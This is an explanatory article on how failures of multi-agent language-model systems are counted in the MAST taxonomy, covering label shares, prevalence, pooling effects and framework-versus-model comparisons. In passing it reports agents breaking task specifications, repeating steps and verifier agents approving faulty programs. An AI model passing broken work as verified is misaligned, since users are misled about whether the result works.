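# How the failures of multi-agent language-model systems vary with framework, task and model

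## The systems, the failure categories and the figures most often cited

In current language-model research, a multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages to complete a task. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and the messages so far, picks an action such as calling a tool or running code, receives the result, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Each agent has its own role or instructions. *Reliability in AI (Agentic) Systems* (Stoica, 2026) gives the usual engineering reasons for dividing work this way. An agent with a narrow role needs to see only part of the material, can have its own tools or model, and can run in parallel with the others. Engineers can also test or replace it separately.

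Multi-agent language-model systems often fail; Stoica puts the failure rate above 50% on hard benchmarks. Much of the discussion of why they fail goes back to a UC Berkeley study that Stoica co-wrote, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected records of 1,642 runs from seven systems and sorted the faults into 14 kinds, grouped under three categories. They called this scheme the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, about 44% of the failure labels fall under system design issues, 32% under inter-agent misalignment and 24% under task verification. Government guidance, engineering papers and the trade press have since cited the study's percentages.

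### One run and the terms it illustrates

Stoica's slides describe a run on AppWorld, a collection of everyday tasks in simulated phone, mail and music apps. A supervisor agent receives a task that involves the phone app, along with an e-mail address and a password. It forwards these to a phone agent with an instruction to log in. The phone agent skips the login and sends code for the task itself to a Python executor. The executor returns a login request, which defines the username as the account's phone number. The phone agent then calls the login function with the e-mail address as the username, and the app rejects the credentials. The phone agent reports this to the supervisor and requests the correct credentials, but omits the information the supervisor needs, that the app expects a phone number.

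The framework here is the software that makes one agent a supervisor and the other a phone agent, and determines who sends messages to whom and when the run stops. The base model is the language model inside the agents, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Either can be changed while the other stays the same. AppWorld is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. The trace is the full record of the run. In the Berkeley data, a trace contains the prompts, the agents' chat histories and the logs from code execution, and the traces that the researchers first read by hand averaged more than 15,000 lines.

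A failure mode is a named kind of fault that an annotator can mark as present or absent in a trace. The missing remark about the phone number fits a mode called information withholding. The same trace might also show other modes, so failures can be counted in more than one way. Suppose one trace shows step repetition and premature termination, and a second shows only step repetition. Step repetition accounts for two of the three labels, so its label share is 67%. It appears in both traces, so its prevalence is 100%. The average is 1.5 labels per trace. Prevalences, unlike label shares, need not add up to 100%. A system's failure profile is the distribution of its failures over the modes or categories, on either count.

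The Berkeley figure of 44% is the share of labels that belong to system design issues. It does not measure the fraction of runs that had a design fault or the fraction that failed because of one.

### The seven systems

Three of the systems wrote small programs, such as a two-player terminal chess game, from short descriptions. In MetaGPT, agents take the roles of a software company, and each produces a document or a piece of code and passes it to the next, as on an assembly line. ChatDev also imitates a software company, but it divides the work into phases such as design, coding and testing, and in each phase two agents with different roles talk to each other. In a ChatDev trace that Stoica reproduces, the chief technology officer and the chief executive officer have up to ten turns to choose a programming language for the chess game. OpenManus is an open-source project modeled on the commercial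 agent Manus, with general-purpose agents that plan and call tools.

The other four systems did other kinds of work. HyperAgent has a planner that directs specialist agents for searching, editing and running code. The study ran it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, where a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. AG2 is a general toolkit for building agents. The study used its MathChat set-up, in which a student agent works with an assistant agent that can run Python, and tested it on mathematics problems and on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Magentic-One, from Microsoft, has an orchestrator that assigns steps to agents for browsing the web, reading files and writing code. It ran on GAIA, whose questions require finding and combining information from web pages and files. The researchers built the seventh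 system, the one in the login example, on AppWorld, with a central supervisor and a separate agent for each app.

Outside the three program-writing systems, then, a change of architecture in this dataset is nearly always a change of task as well.

### The three categories and their fourteen modes

System design issues are faults that the authors attribute to the design of a system's roles, instructions and stopping rules. In Stoica's example from ChatDev, the chief product officer agent closed a discussion without waiting for the chief executive agent to decide. Adding an explicit decision step for the chief executive improved performance by 9.4% with the same base model.

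Inter-agent misalignment covers faults in how agents share information, ask each other questions and act on what they are told, as in the login run. It also includes mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions, which can occur with only one agent.

Task verification covers quality control at the end. Stoica's example is again a chess program, for which the request specified moves in standard notation. The verifying agent approved the program because the code ran, but the program did not accept standard notation and let pawns move backwards.

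The table lists all 14 modes with their label shares in the NeurIPS 2025 version. The category totals are sums of the mode shares.

| Category | Failure mode | What the annotator marks | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
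| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished steps without progress | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead despite unclear information | 6.8% |
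| | Task derailment | The work drifts from the assigned task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on what another needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has sent | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
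| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place and passes a faulty result | 9.1% |

Four modes make up 53% of all labels: step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch, unawareness of termination conditions and disobeying the task specification. Information withholding, which the login run illustrates clearly, is the rarest of the fourteen modes.

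The name "system design issues" also implies a cause, which the labels do not test. An annotator who marks step repetition has seen an agent repeat a step, but the reason may be that the framework gives the agent no record of finished work or that the base model overlooks the record it has. The ChatDev experiment is evidence that a design change can remove one such fault in one system. It does not establish that the other labels in the category have the same kind of cause, so "44% system design" is best read as the combined share of five observed behaviours that the authors chose to group together.

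### How people and a language model assigned the labels

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material they study. Expert annotators read about 150 traces, named the faults they found, and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reading over a thousand more traces by hand was impractical, so the researchers prompted a language model to mark which of the 14 modes each trace contains, and applied this LLM annotator to the 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at a kappa of 0.77. The published shares are therefore based on a language model's judgments, using categories that people developed from a much smaller set of traces.

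### What people use the 44% for

The figure could apply to multi-agent systems in general, in which case somebody building a new one should expect roughly the same breakdown, or it could apply only to this sample. ChatDev and MetaGPT together supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, AG2 supplied 597, Magentic-One 195, and HyperAgent, OpenManus and the AppWorld system 30 each. The base models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all now old. An earlier version of the study, with about 200 traces, put the three categories at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those numbers as the MAST breakdown. Stoica's own summary of the breakdown is that no category dominates, but others have drawn much stronger conclusions from it.

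One use is to decide what is responsible for a failure. Cemri and colleagues argue that better base models will not remove the full range of failures, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this argument to support using redundancy and consensus among agents instead of improving individual agents. That conclusion goes well beyond the MAST data. Several copies of an agent with the same faulty stopping rule will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote among them will not reveal it.

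The trade press has made stronger claims. In *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, Hayes describes the traces as production failures, but they come from benchmark runs. The 79% matches the sum of two categories in the earlier version, specification issues (the older name for system design issues) and inter-agent misalignment, so the headline counts every coordination fault as a specification fault. Hayes also contrasts specification and coordination problems with failures of infrastructure or models, but a reasoning-action mismatch is at least as plausibly a weakness of the base model as of anything around it.

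The figures are also used to rank fixes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that communication failures are among the most common in agentic deployments, citing the Berkeley finding that roughly one failure in three was miscoordination between agents. They recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text, as one of the most valuable controls. In their example, a travel-booking agent receives a form with the departure airport left blank, so it asks for the airport instead of guessing.

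The recommendation is sensible, but the one-in-three figure supports it less than it seems to. Of the 32.3 percentage points under inter-agent misalignment, 13.2 are reasoning-action mismatches and 7.4 are task derailment, and a form with fixed fields would not obviously prevent either. A blank field would most directly catch two modes, failing to ask for clarification and withholding information, which together make up 7.6% of labels. A builder who ranked fixes by how common each failure mode is would probably start with repeated steps and stopping rules.

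*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST to decide where human judgment should enter an automated system. It matches the three categories to three places for a check: the task and role specifications, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint output. This argument depends much less on the percentages. If the shares were 20%, 50% and 30%, the three places would be the same, and only the case for spending more effort on one of them would change.

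The Berkeley figures have also been reported as results for a different system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in computer infrastructure, using as its baseline a single agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. An appendix presents MAST percentages as prevalence rates across the runs of the paper's own agent, but all 14 figures and the three category totals match the Berkeley shares to the decimal. They cannot be prevalences for those runs, because the appendix gives incorrect verification as 9.1%, and the paper also reports it in 14% to 50% of successful traces and 66% to 94% of failed ones, depending on the base model. Its overall prevalence must therefore be at least 14%. The Berkeley numbers were most likely carried over with the taxonomy diagram.

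Jha and colleagues nonetheless build on these figures. They propose moving control of the investigation out of the language model and into deterministic software, and they write that this eliminates the system design and task verification failures, which make up over two-thirds of the total in the borrowed figures. In their own tests, the design achieved a sevenfold average gain over the baseline on a measure of consistent accuracy. That gain is evidence for the design, but the two-thirds figure comes from other agents working on chess programs, mathematics problems and web searches.

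## Choosing what to count, and how the mix of the sample sets the answer

Researchers can summarise the MAST labels from a few hundred traces in several ways, and two summaries of the same labels can support opposite conclusions. When the traces come from several systems, the result also depends on how many traces there are from each system and how many labels those traces tend to receive.

### Label share, prevalence and labels per trace

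Suppose a sample has $N$ traces, and an annotator marks mode $j$ in $c_j$ of them. A trace can receive each mode only once, so $c_j$ is also the number of labels for that mode. Let $L$ be the total number of labels over all modes. As formulas, the three measures are:

- label share of mode $j$ = $c_j / L$
- prevalence of mode $j$ = $c_j / N$
- labels per trace, $m$ = $L / N$

Prevalence therefore equals label share multiplied by labels per trace, $m$. Readers can work out from a published share how many runs a fault affected only if the study also reports $m$.

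In the NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the caption of the main figure uses "prevalence" for percentages that add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels, not of traces. An appendix lists 96 labels for ignoring another agent's input in just 400 of the 1,642 traces. That failure mode has only 1.9% of all labels, so the whole collection must have at least about 4,900, or about three per trace. Step repetition has 15.7% of the labels, so it must appear in about 47% of traces or more, not in the 15.7% that "prevalence" implies.

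A category's share of the labels can also rise while its count falls. The same appendix covers 100 MetaGPT runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023, and 100 with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Task verification received 137 labels with CodeLlama and 130 with Qwen. Its share rose from 24% to 61% because the labels in the other two categories fell from 443 to 83. A reader who compared only the shares could conclude that Qwen made verification much worse.

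Prevalence avoids this problem but has others. One repeated step counts the same as forty, and a long trace gives an agent more chances to make each mistake. Prevalences also cannot be added up within a category, because the same trace can show several modes. In 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen, step repetition appears in 96 traces and unawareness of termination conditions in 94, so at least 90 traces have both. An agent that does not notice it has finished will often repeat itself, and the two labels may then record a single fault. Cemri and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.63 between modes and warn that an automated annotator may conflate modes with similar symptoms. Label shares count such a fault twice. System design issues make up 78% of ChatDev's labels in this sample, but would make up just under 70% if the two modes were counted as one.

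The number of failure labels per trace need not follow the rate at which a system fails its tasks. *MASIF* (2026) counts what it calls implicit failures in several systems. Magentic-One, on the GAIA benchmark, had 383 of them in 165 traces, or 2.3 per trace, and failed 68% of its tasks. MrlX, on a web research benchmark, had only 1.2 per trace but failed 96%. The tasks and base models differ, so these figures don't rank the two systems, but they do show that a run can fail on one mistake or recover from several. The count also depends on how thorough the annotator is. Two people who audited 45 of the *MASIF* traces reviewed 73 existing annotations and found 21 failures that the language-model annotator had missed.

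### Which runs to include, and whether to pick a main fault

The Berkeley shares cover both successful and failed runs. Successful runs can contain faults too, and Jha and colleagues found incorrect verification in many of theirs. A profile of all runs therefore includes mistakes that did no harm. Profiling only the failed runs comes closer to what a developer usually wants to know, although a fault found in a failed run may not have caused the failure.

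*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a paper on agents that learn when to consult a stronger model, uses only failed runs. It gives each run any number of MAST labels and one primary failure mode, and bases its main comparisons on the primary mode. Counting only primary modes can greatly change the failure profile. Suppose ten failed runs all show step repetition, task derailment and incorrect verification, and the annotator judges step repetition to be the main fault each time. If every label is counted, a third of the failures fall in each MAST category, but if only primary modes are counted, all of them fall under system design.

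When each failed run gets one primary label, it counts once, so systems whose traces would otherwise get many labels don't dominate the counts. However, annotators must make a harder judgment about which fault mattered most. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary mode and cites the MAST annotator's 94% accuracy as a reference point, but agreeing on one mode out of 14 is much harder than the task behind the 94%, which was to make a separate yes-or-no decision on each mode. Most modes are absent from a typical trace, so an annotator who never marked any would still be right most of the time.

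### How pooling combines several systems

A single breakdown for several systems is a weighted average of their separate profiles. If system $s$ supplies $n_s$ traces with $m_s$ labels each, and a fraction $q_{sk}$ of its labels falls in category $k$, the pooled share of that category is

$$Q_k = \frac{\sum_s n_s\, m_s\, q_{sk}}{\sum_s n_s\, m_s}$$

The product $n_s m_s$ is the number of labels from system $s$, so a system gets more weight if it has more traces or more labels per trace.

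In an invented example, System A receives three labels per trace, split 60/30/10 between system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. System B receives one label per trace, split 20/20/60.

| Sample | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| System B alone | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Equal numbers of traces | 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
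| Four B traces for each A trace | 37% | 24% | 39% |

With equal numbers of traces, three quarters of the labels come from A, and system design looks like the main problem. With four B traces for each A trace, task verification is slightly ahead, even though neither system has changed.

A researcher could instead average the two profiles with equal weight, which gives 40/25/35 regardless of the number of traces. Sample size and systems with many labels then no longer affect the result, but it still depends on which systems are included. Pooled prevalence lies in between, because it weights each system by its number of traces rather than its number of labels. None of these is the correct average for "multi-agent systems", because nobody has defined the population it should describe.

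### What the 1,642 traces contain

Nobody drew the Berkeley sample to represent the multi-agent systems in use. The paper's configuration table gives these totals:

| System | Traces | Part of the sample | Tasks | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 597 | 36% | Mathematics, MMLU | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| MetaGPT | 430 | 26% | Small programs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen, CodeLlama |
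| ChatDev | 330 | 20% | Small programs | GPT-4o, Qwen, CodeLlama |
| Magentic-One | 195 | 12% | GAIA | GPT-4o |
| HyperAgent | 30 | 2% | SWE-bench Lite | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| AppWorld system | 30 | 2% | App tasks | GPT-4o |
| OpenManus | 30 | 2% | Small programs | GPT-4o |

Half of the traces, 820, come from coding tasks, 429 from mathematics problems and 168 from MMLU. Even if AppWorld had a completely different mix of failures from the other tasks, the pooled figures would hardly show it.

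The choice of base models affects the results even more when failure shares are calculated from labels rather than traces. CodeLlama-7B powered the agents in 200 traces, or 12% of the sample, but those traces received roughly 28% of all labels. They averaged 6.9 labels each, compared with 2.5 for the 200 traces with Qwen. CodeLlama and Qwen together account for nearly all the labels for ignoring another agent's input, and that mode's 1.9% share mostly reflects the behavior of one weak model in two program-writing systems.

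Users of the public data have worked from different sets of traces, each of which would give a different breakdown of failures. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a web page that summarises the labels, both use a release with 1,242 traces. That release lacks 400 of the full 1,642, the same as the number of Qwen and CodeLlama traces, and the Stanford page lists only GPT-4o and Claude systems. The release held all 1,642 by 27 August 2026, when *ToMAS* (2026) downloaded it to build a test of how agents reason about each other. *MASIF* kept 1,048 of the traces, leaving out those without a checkable outcome and those its authors could not reproduce.

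The labels also appear to contain a copying error. Cemri and colleagues report how often each mode occurred in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. The percentages fit 30 runs of each system. Converted to counts, they give each system 37 labels, and the two systems' totals match for all 14 modes. Two such different systems are unlikely to match this closely by chance. The averages on the Stanford AIMS Lab page imply 37 labels for AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus as well. They also imply 244 labels for 100 runs of MetaGPT with Claude. If the smaller samples of MetaGPT and ChatDev have 37 labels each, the averages imply 244 for each system's 100-run GPT-4o sample too.

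Somebody most likely attached the same set of annotations to several systems while assembling the data. Other charts in the paper show clearly different profiles for ChatDev and MetaGPT, so the problem does not affect every analysis, but it may affect the headline shares. The labels on the Stanford page and from the 400 Qwen and CodeLlama traces total about 4,950, just above the minimum that the published shares require. Anyone who recomputes a breakdown from downloaded data should first check whether different systems have identical labels.

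### Three versions of one breakdown

The paper has three main versions, and each reports its own percentages. The percentages in the two earlier versions have enough decimal places to work out how many labels they were calculated from.

| Version | Traces | Systems | Labels | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 151 | 5 | 382 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
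| 200-trace version | about 200 | 7 | 601 | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1,642 | 7 | 4,900 or more | 44% | 32% | 24% |

Task verification's share of labels fell by ten percentage points between the March 2025 version and the 200-trace version. Its number of labels rose slightly, from 120 to 128, but the other two categories together grew much faster, from 262 to 473. The new version added Magentic-One and OpenManus, though they may not account for the whole shift.

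The counts rule that out. In the March 2025 version, every mode had at least six labels, but in the 200-trace version, disobeying the role specification had three and ignoring another agent's input had one. Adding traces cannot reduce a count, so the researchers must also have relabelled or replaced some of the original traces. The published totals don't show how much of the shift came from the new systems and how much from the new labels.

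The change in the NeurIPS version is easier to analyse because the paper gives separate counts for the Qwen and CodeLlama runs. Half of the labels on those 400 traces fall under system design and a quarter under inter-agent misalignment. Subtracting them leaves a split of about 41/36/23 for the other 1,242 traces, close to the 42/37/21 of the 200-trace version. Adding two open models is therefore enough to account for most of the change in the headline figures. The two samples still differ in composition, since AG2 supplies nearly half of the 1,242 traces, a far larger share than in a sample of about 200 divided among seven systems.

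The category names changed as well. The category now called "system design issues" was "specification and system design failures" in March 2025 and "specification issues" in the 200-trace version. An abstract on the NeurIPS website still uses "specification issues" even though the dataset had passed 1,000 traces by then, so the renaming did not coincide with the growth of the sample. The category's short description also changed. At first it included agents' behavior, such as violating constraints and adhering poorly to roles. The later wording attributes the failures to developers' design decisions and ambiguous prompts.

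The appendix definitions of the 14 modes are the same in the March 2025 and NeurIPS versions, so they cannot explain the shift in shares. But the new category names can mislead readers about what the shares contain. "Task verification" was originally called "task verification and termination". It still includes premature termination, so only 17.3 of its 23.5 percentage points concern missing or faulty checks.

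### Whether a balanced breakdown shows an unbiased taxonomy

In March 2025, Cemri and colleagues wrote that the lack of a dominant category demonstrated the robustness of their taxonomy, MAST. In the 200-trace version, they take it to suggest that MAST captures diverse failures "rather than reflecting biases from specific system designs". This view has some support, because a scheme made for one kind of system might put nearly every failure of other systems into one category, or leave a category almost empty, and the pooled shares show neither.

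Pooling can produce a balanced total from systems that are each very unbalanced. If three systems have equal numbers of labels, and each has 80% of its labels in a different category and 10% in each of the other two, the pooled labels split evenly into thirds. The Berkeley data contain a partial case of this. With Qwen as the base model, 78% of ChatDev's labels fall under system design and 61% of MetaGPT's fall under task verification. Pooling 100 traces of each gives 56% system design, 31% task verification and 13% in the third category. With two MetaGPT traces for every ChatDev trace, the split would be 46%, 40% and 14%. System design and task verification would then look like problems of similar size, although neither system has that profile.

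The grouping of the failure modes matters as much as the mix. Moving reasoning-action mismatch from inter-agent misalignment to system design would raise system design's share from 44% to 57% and lower inter-agent misalignment's from 32% to 19%, without changing a single label. The researchers also derived the categories from traces of only five of the seven systems. The categories should fit those five reasonably well, so an even spread of failures across the categories is weak evidence about systems built differently.

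Separate profiles for each system are more informative than pooled results. The 200-trace version provides them, and notes that AppWorld suffers from premature termination and OpenManus from step repetition. It also warns that the systems worked on different tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. One would expect profiles to differ this much if the balance came from pooling the systems.

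### Which figures later papers quote

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still quotes the older label shares, from the 200-trace version. It also states that a system's total failure rate is the union of MAST failures and the silent failures it describes, but label shares cannot help to calculate that rate.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agent failures, also give 42% for specification issues, 37% for inter-agent misalignment and 21% for verification. They conclude that the first two categories together account for a substantial majority of failures. These categories do have a substantial majority of the labels in every version, with 69% in March 2025, 79% in the 200-trace version and 77% in the NeurIPS version. A conclusion about verification would be less secure, because its share fell from 31% to 21% and then rose to 24%.

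Elina (2026) takes more care in *Maat*, which presents a program that checks what one agent hands to the next against a written contract. The paper quotes the 44.2/32.3/23.5 breakdown and identifies it as the current revision. An appendix matches individual failure modes to Maat's checks but omits how common each mode is, because the latest percentages differ from those in earlier drafts and Elina did not want to mix revisions.

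The precaution is worthwhile for individual failure modes. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 11.65% of the labels in the 200-trace version, making it the third most common of the 14 modes. In the NeurIPS version, it accounts for 6.8% and ranks eighth.

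## Comparing frameworks on the same task and model

A single system's failure profile is easier to interpret than one pooled across systems, but it still mixes the effects of the framework, the task and the base model. To isolate the framework's effect, researchers have to run different frameworks on the same tasks with the same model. The few studies that do this show that switching frameworks can completely change which failures are most common. The size of the change depends heavily on the base model, and researchers' explanations for it often fit only some of their data.

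### Seven systems, each with its own task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* charts the failure modes in the first 30 traces from each of its seven systems. The AppWorld system often stops before the task is complete. OpenManus tends to repeat steps, and HyperAgent both repeats steps and approves faulty results. Cemri and colleagues suggest a cause only for AppWorld. Its supervisor exchanges messages with each app agent separately (a star topology) and has no fixed workflow to show when the job is finished.

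That may be right, but we can't confirm it from the chart. AppWorld is the only system in the set that works on app tasks, and another framework might stop early on them too. Magentic-One also has a star topology, and the authors do not name early stopping as its typical fault, but it answers GAIA questions, so the two systems differ in task as well as framework. HyperAgent is even harder to interpret because it is the only one of the seven that ran on SWE-bench Lite and, in these 30-trace samples, the only one that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its repeated steps could come from its planner, from the difficulty of fixing bugs in large projects, or from Claude.

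The chart's caption warns that the profiles are not a performance comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the authors observe that systems with explicit verifiers, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, generally have fewer failures in this chart, and they take this as a sign that explicit checks help. Both systems were writing small programs from ProgramDev, a set of 30 tasks that the researchers deliberately kept fairly easy, so the low counts could be due to the tasks rather than the verifiers.

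ChatDev, MetaGPT and OpenManus are the chart's one matched group, since all three ran on ProgramDev with GPT-4o. OpenManus's repeated steps are therefore the only one of these patterns that readers can compare fairly with other frameworks. The chart is more reliable for this comparison than the downloaded labels, because the apparent copying error in the public data gives all three systems 37 labels.

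### ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same hundred programs

Cemri and colleagues extended ProgramDev to 100 tasks, naming the new set ProgramDev-v2, and ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on it, both with GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev under system design issues and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many under task verification.

These figures compare numbers of failures, so they do not give either system's label shares. For two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, an appendix lists how many of the 100 traces show each mode. Adding up the modes gives the following profiles:

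| Base model | Framework | Labels | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev | 293 | 230 (78%) | 34 (12%) | 29 (10%) |
| | MetaGPT | 213 | 51 (24%) | 32 (15%) | 130 (61%) |
| CodeLlama-7B | ChatDev | 801 | 361 (45%) | 279 (35%) | 161 (20%) |
| | MetaGPT | 580 | 304 (52%) | 139 (24%) | 137 (24%) |

ChatDev and MetaGPT have almost opposite failure profiles with Qwen but similar ones with CodeLlama. To make ChatDev's breakdown match MetaGPT's, one would have to move 55% of the labels to a different category with Qwen, but only 11% with CodeLlama. Someone who tested only CodeLlama could therefore reasonably conclude that the choice between these frameworks hardly affects the mix of failures.

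The GPT-4o result falls between the two. All three models can be compared by the ratio of verification labels to all labels in the other two categories. This ratio is higher for MetaGPT than for ChatDev with every model, but the factor varies widely, from 1.2 with CodeLlama to roughly four to five with GPT-4o and 14 with Qwen. By raw count, MetaGPT has more verification failures than ChatDev with GPT-4o and Qwen but 15% fewer with CodeLlama.

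With Qwen, MetaGPT has 27% fewer labels in total than ChatDev, and with CodeLlama it has 28% fewer. In this data, the framework's effect on how many faults the annotator found was therefore similar for both models, but its effect on the kinds of fault differed between them.

With CodeLlama, the two frameworks look similar partly because MAST counts each failure mode only once per trace. Step repetition appears in 97 of 100 ChatDev traces and 99 of 100 MetaGPT traces, so the counts would not show whether agents repeated themselves more often in one framework. The three broad categories also hide differences between individual modes. Reasoning-action mismatch appears in 93 ChatDev traces but only 18 MetaGPT traces, and unexplained conversation restarts appear in 50 and 9, respectively.

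### Whether the proposed causes fit the counts

Cemri and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o result to how each framework organises its work. MetaGPT's prompts contain standard operating procedures, which are step-by-step instructions for each role. They suggest that these reduce system design failures by keeping agents on task and in their roles, and that ChatDev's separate phases for reviewing and testing code reduce verification failures. They did not test either explanation, but the counts for the open models allow a partial check.

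| Failure mode (traces out of 100) | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Disobey role specification | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
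| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

With Qwen, most of MetaGPT's advantage over ChatDev under system design comes from step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions, which account for 152 of the 179 labels that separate the frameworks. The two modes for disobeying the task and the role account for only 26, although they should account for most of the advantage if operating procedures work by keeping agents to their instructions. A procedure also probably helps little if the model cannot follow it. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT's agents kept to their roles much better than ChatDev's but broke the task specification in more traces.

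ChatDev's stopping rule is a more likely cause of most of the gap. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted the messages in each phase of ChatDev's work on *E2EDev*, their benchmark of web development tasks. In one phase, two agents only have to choose a programming language, and the phase ends when one of them writes the language's name in a set format. Models often write that they have finished instead of giving the name, so the conversation continues. In the code review phases, every model tested reached the maximum number of turns. Even an extra space can prevent the software from recognising the line that ends a phase.

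An annotator who reads such a trace sees agents going over finished work, and could mark both step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions, even though the agents may have tried to stop. Liu and colleagues used other models and tasks, so this explanation may not cover every such label in the Berkeley data. It does fit the ChatDev counts, where the termination mode appears in 94 traces with Qwen and 97 with CodeLlama, although the models differ greatly in ability. The model seems to matter much more in MetaGPT, where each role passes its product to the next and the count rises from 3 with Qwen to 76 with CodeLlama.

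The explanation for verification failures is better supported, at least with Qwen. ChatDev has 28 labels for missing or incorrect checks and MetaGPT has 83, as one would expect if review and test phases help. But nearly half of the total gap under task verification comes from premature termination, which appears in one ChatDev trace and 47 MetaGPT traces. A ChatDev conversation that runs to its turn limit can hardly end too early. Because MAST counts running too long as a system design issue and stopping too soon as a task verification failure, this difference in how runs end adds to the gap between the frameworks in both categories.

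With CodeLlama, ChatDev loses its advantage in checking. It has 136 labels for missing or incorrect checks, compared with 111 for MetaGPT. Extra review phases give a weak reviewer more chances to approve bad code.

### Changing one part of a framework

Even a perfectly matched comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT cannot show which part of the framework matters, because the two differ in many ways. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) lists five dimensions: how frameworks control the workflow, store memory, plan and specialise agents, and which agents can communicate. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found substantial variation even within one of these dimensions, which agents can communicate. In many of the frameworks it covers, agents communicate mainly through structured function calls rather than free conversation.

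Cemri and colleagues avoided this problem in experiments on ChatDev by changing one part and keeping the rest fixed. The original system completed 25% of 32 programming tasks similar to ProgramDev. It completed 34.4% with stricter rules on who may close a discussion and with verifiers told to check task-specific edge cases, which is the 9.4-point gain in Stoica's example. A separate version could return to earlier steps until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, up to a fixed number of rounds. That version completed 40.6%. These gains amount to three and five more programs, respectively. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions where the original already scored 89.6%, the same changes added 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

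The researchers also relabelled the traces after each change. They report that failure modes became less frequent, and that changes to the topology (how the agents are arranged) worked better than changes to the prompts, both in ChatDev and in a similar experiment on AG2. For AG2, the accuracy figures do not support that ranking. On 200 mathematics problems, better prompts raised accuracy with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new topology raised it only to 85.5%. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 89% with the better prompts and 88.8% with the new topology. A developer who compared designs only by their failure labels might therefore choose one that solves fewer problems.

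### Six frameworks building the same web applications

Liu and colleagues compared frameworks more broadly on equal terms. Their benchmark has 46 small web applications, such as calculators and games, described by 244 detailed requirements. They ran each application through six set-ups with each of six base models. The set-ups were a plain language model with a single prompt, the single-agent framework GPT-Engineer, and four multi-agent frameworks: Self-Collaboration, MapCoder, ChatDev and MetaGPT.

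On ProgramDev-v2 with GPT-4o, Cemri and colleagues judged that MetaGPT generally did better than ChatDev because it had fewer failures in two of the three categories. But on the web applications with the same model, ChatDev fully satisfied 42.7% of requirements and MetaGPT satisfied none. MetaGPT's best result with any of the six models was 5.4%. GPT-4o without a framework reached 46%.

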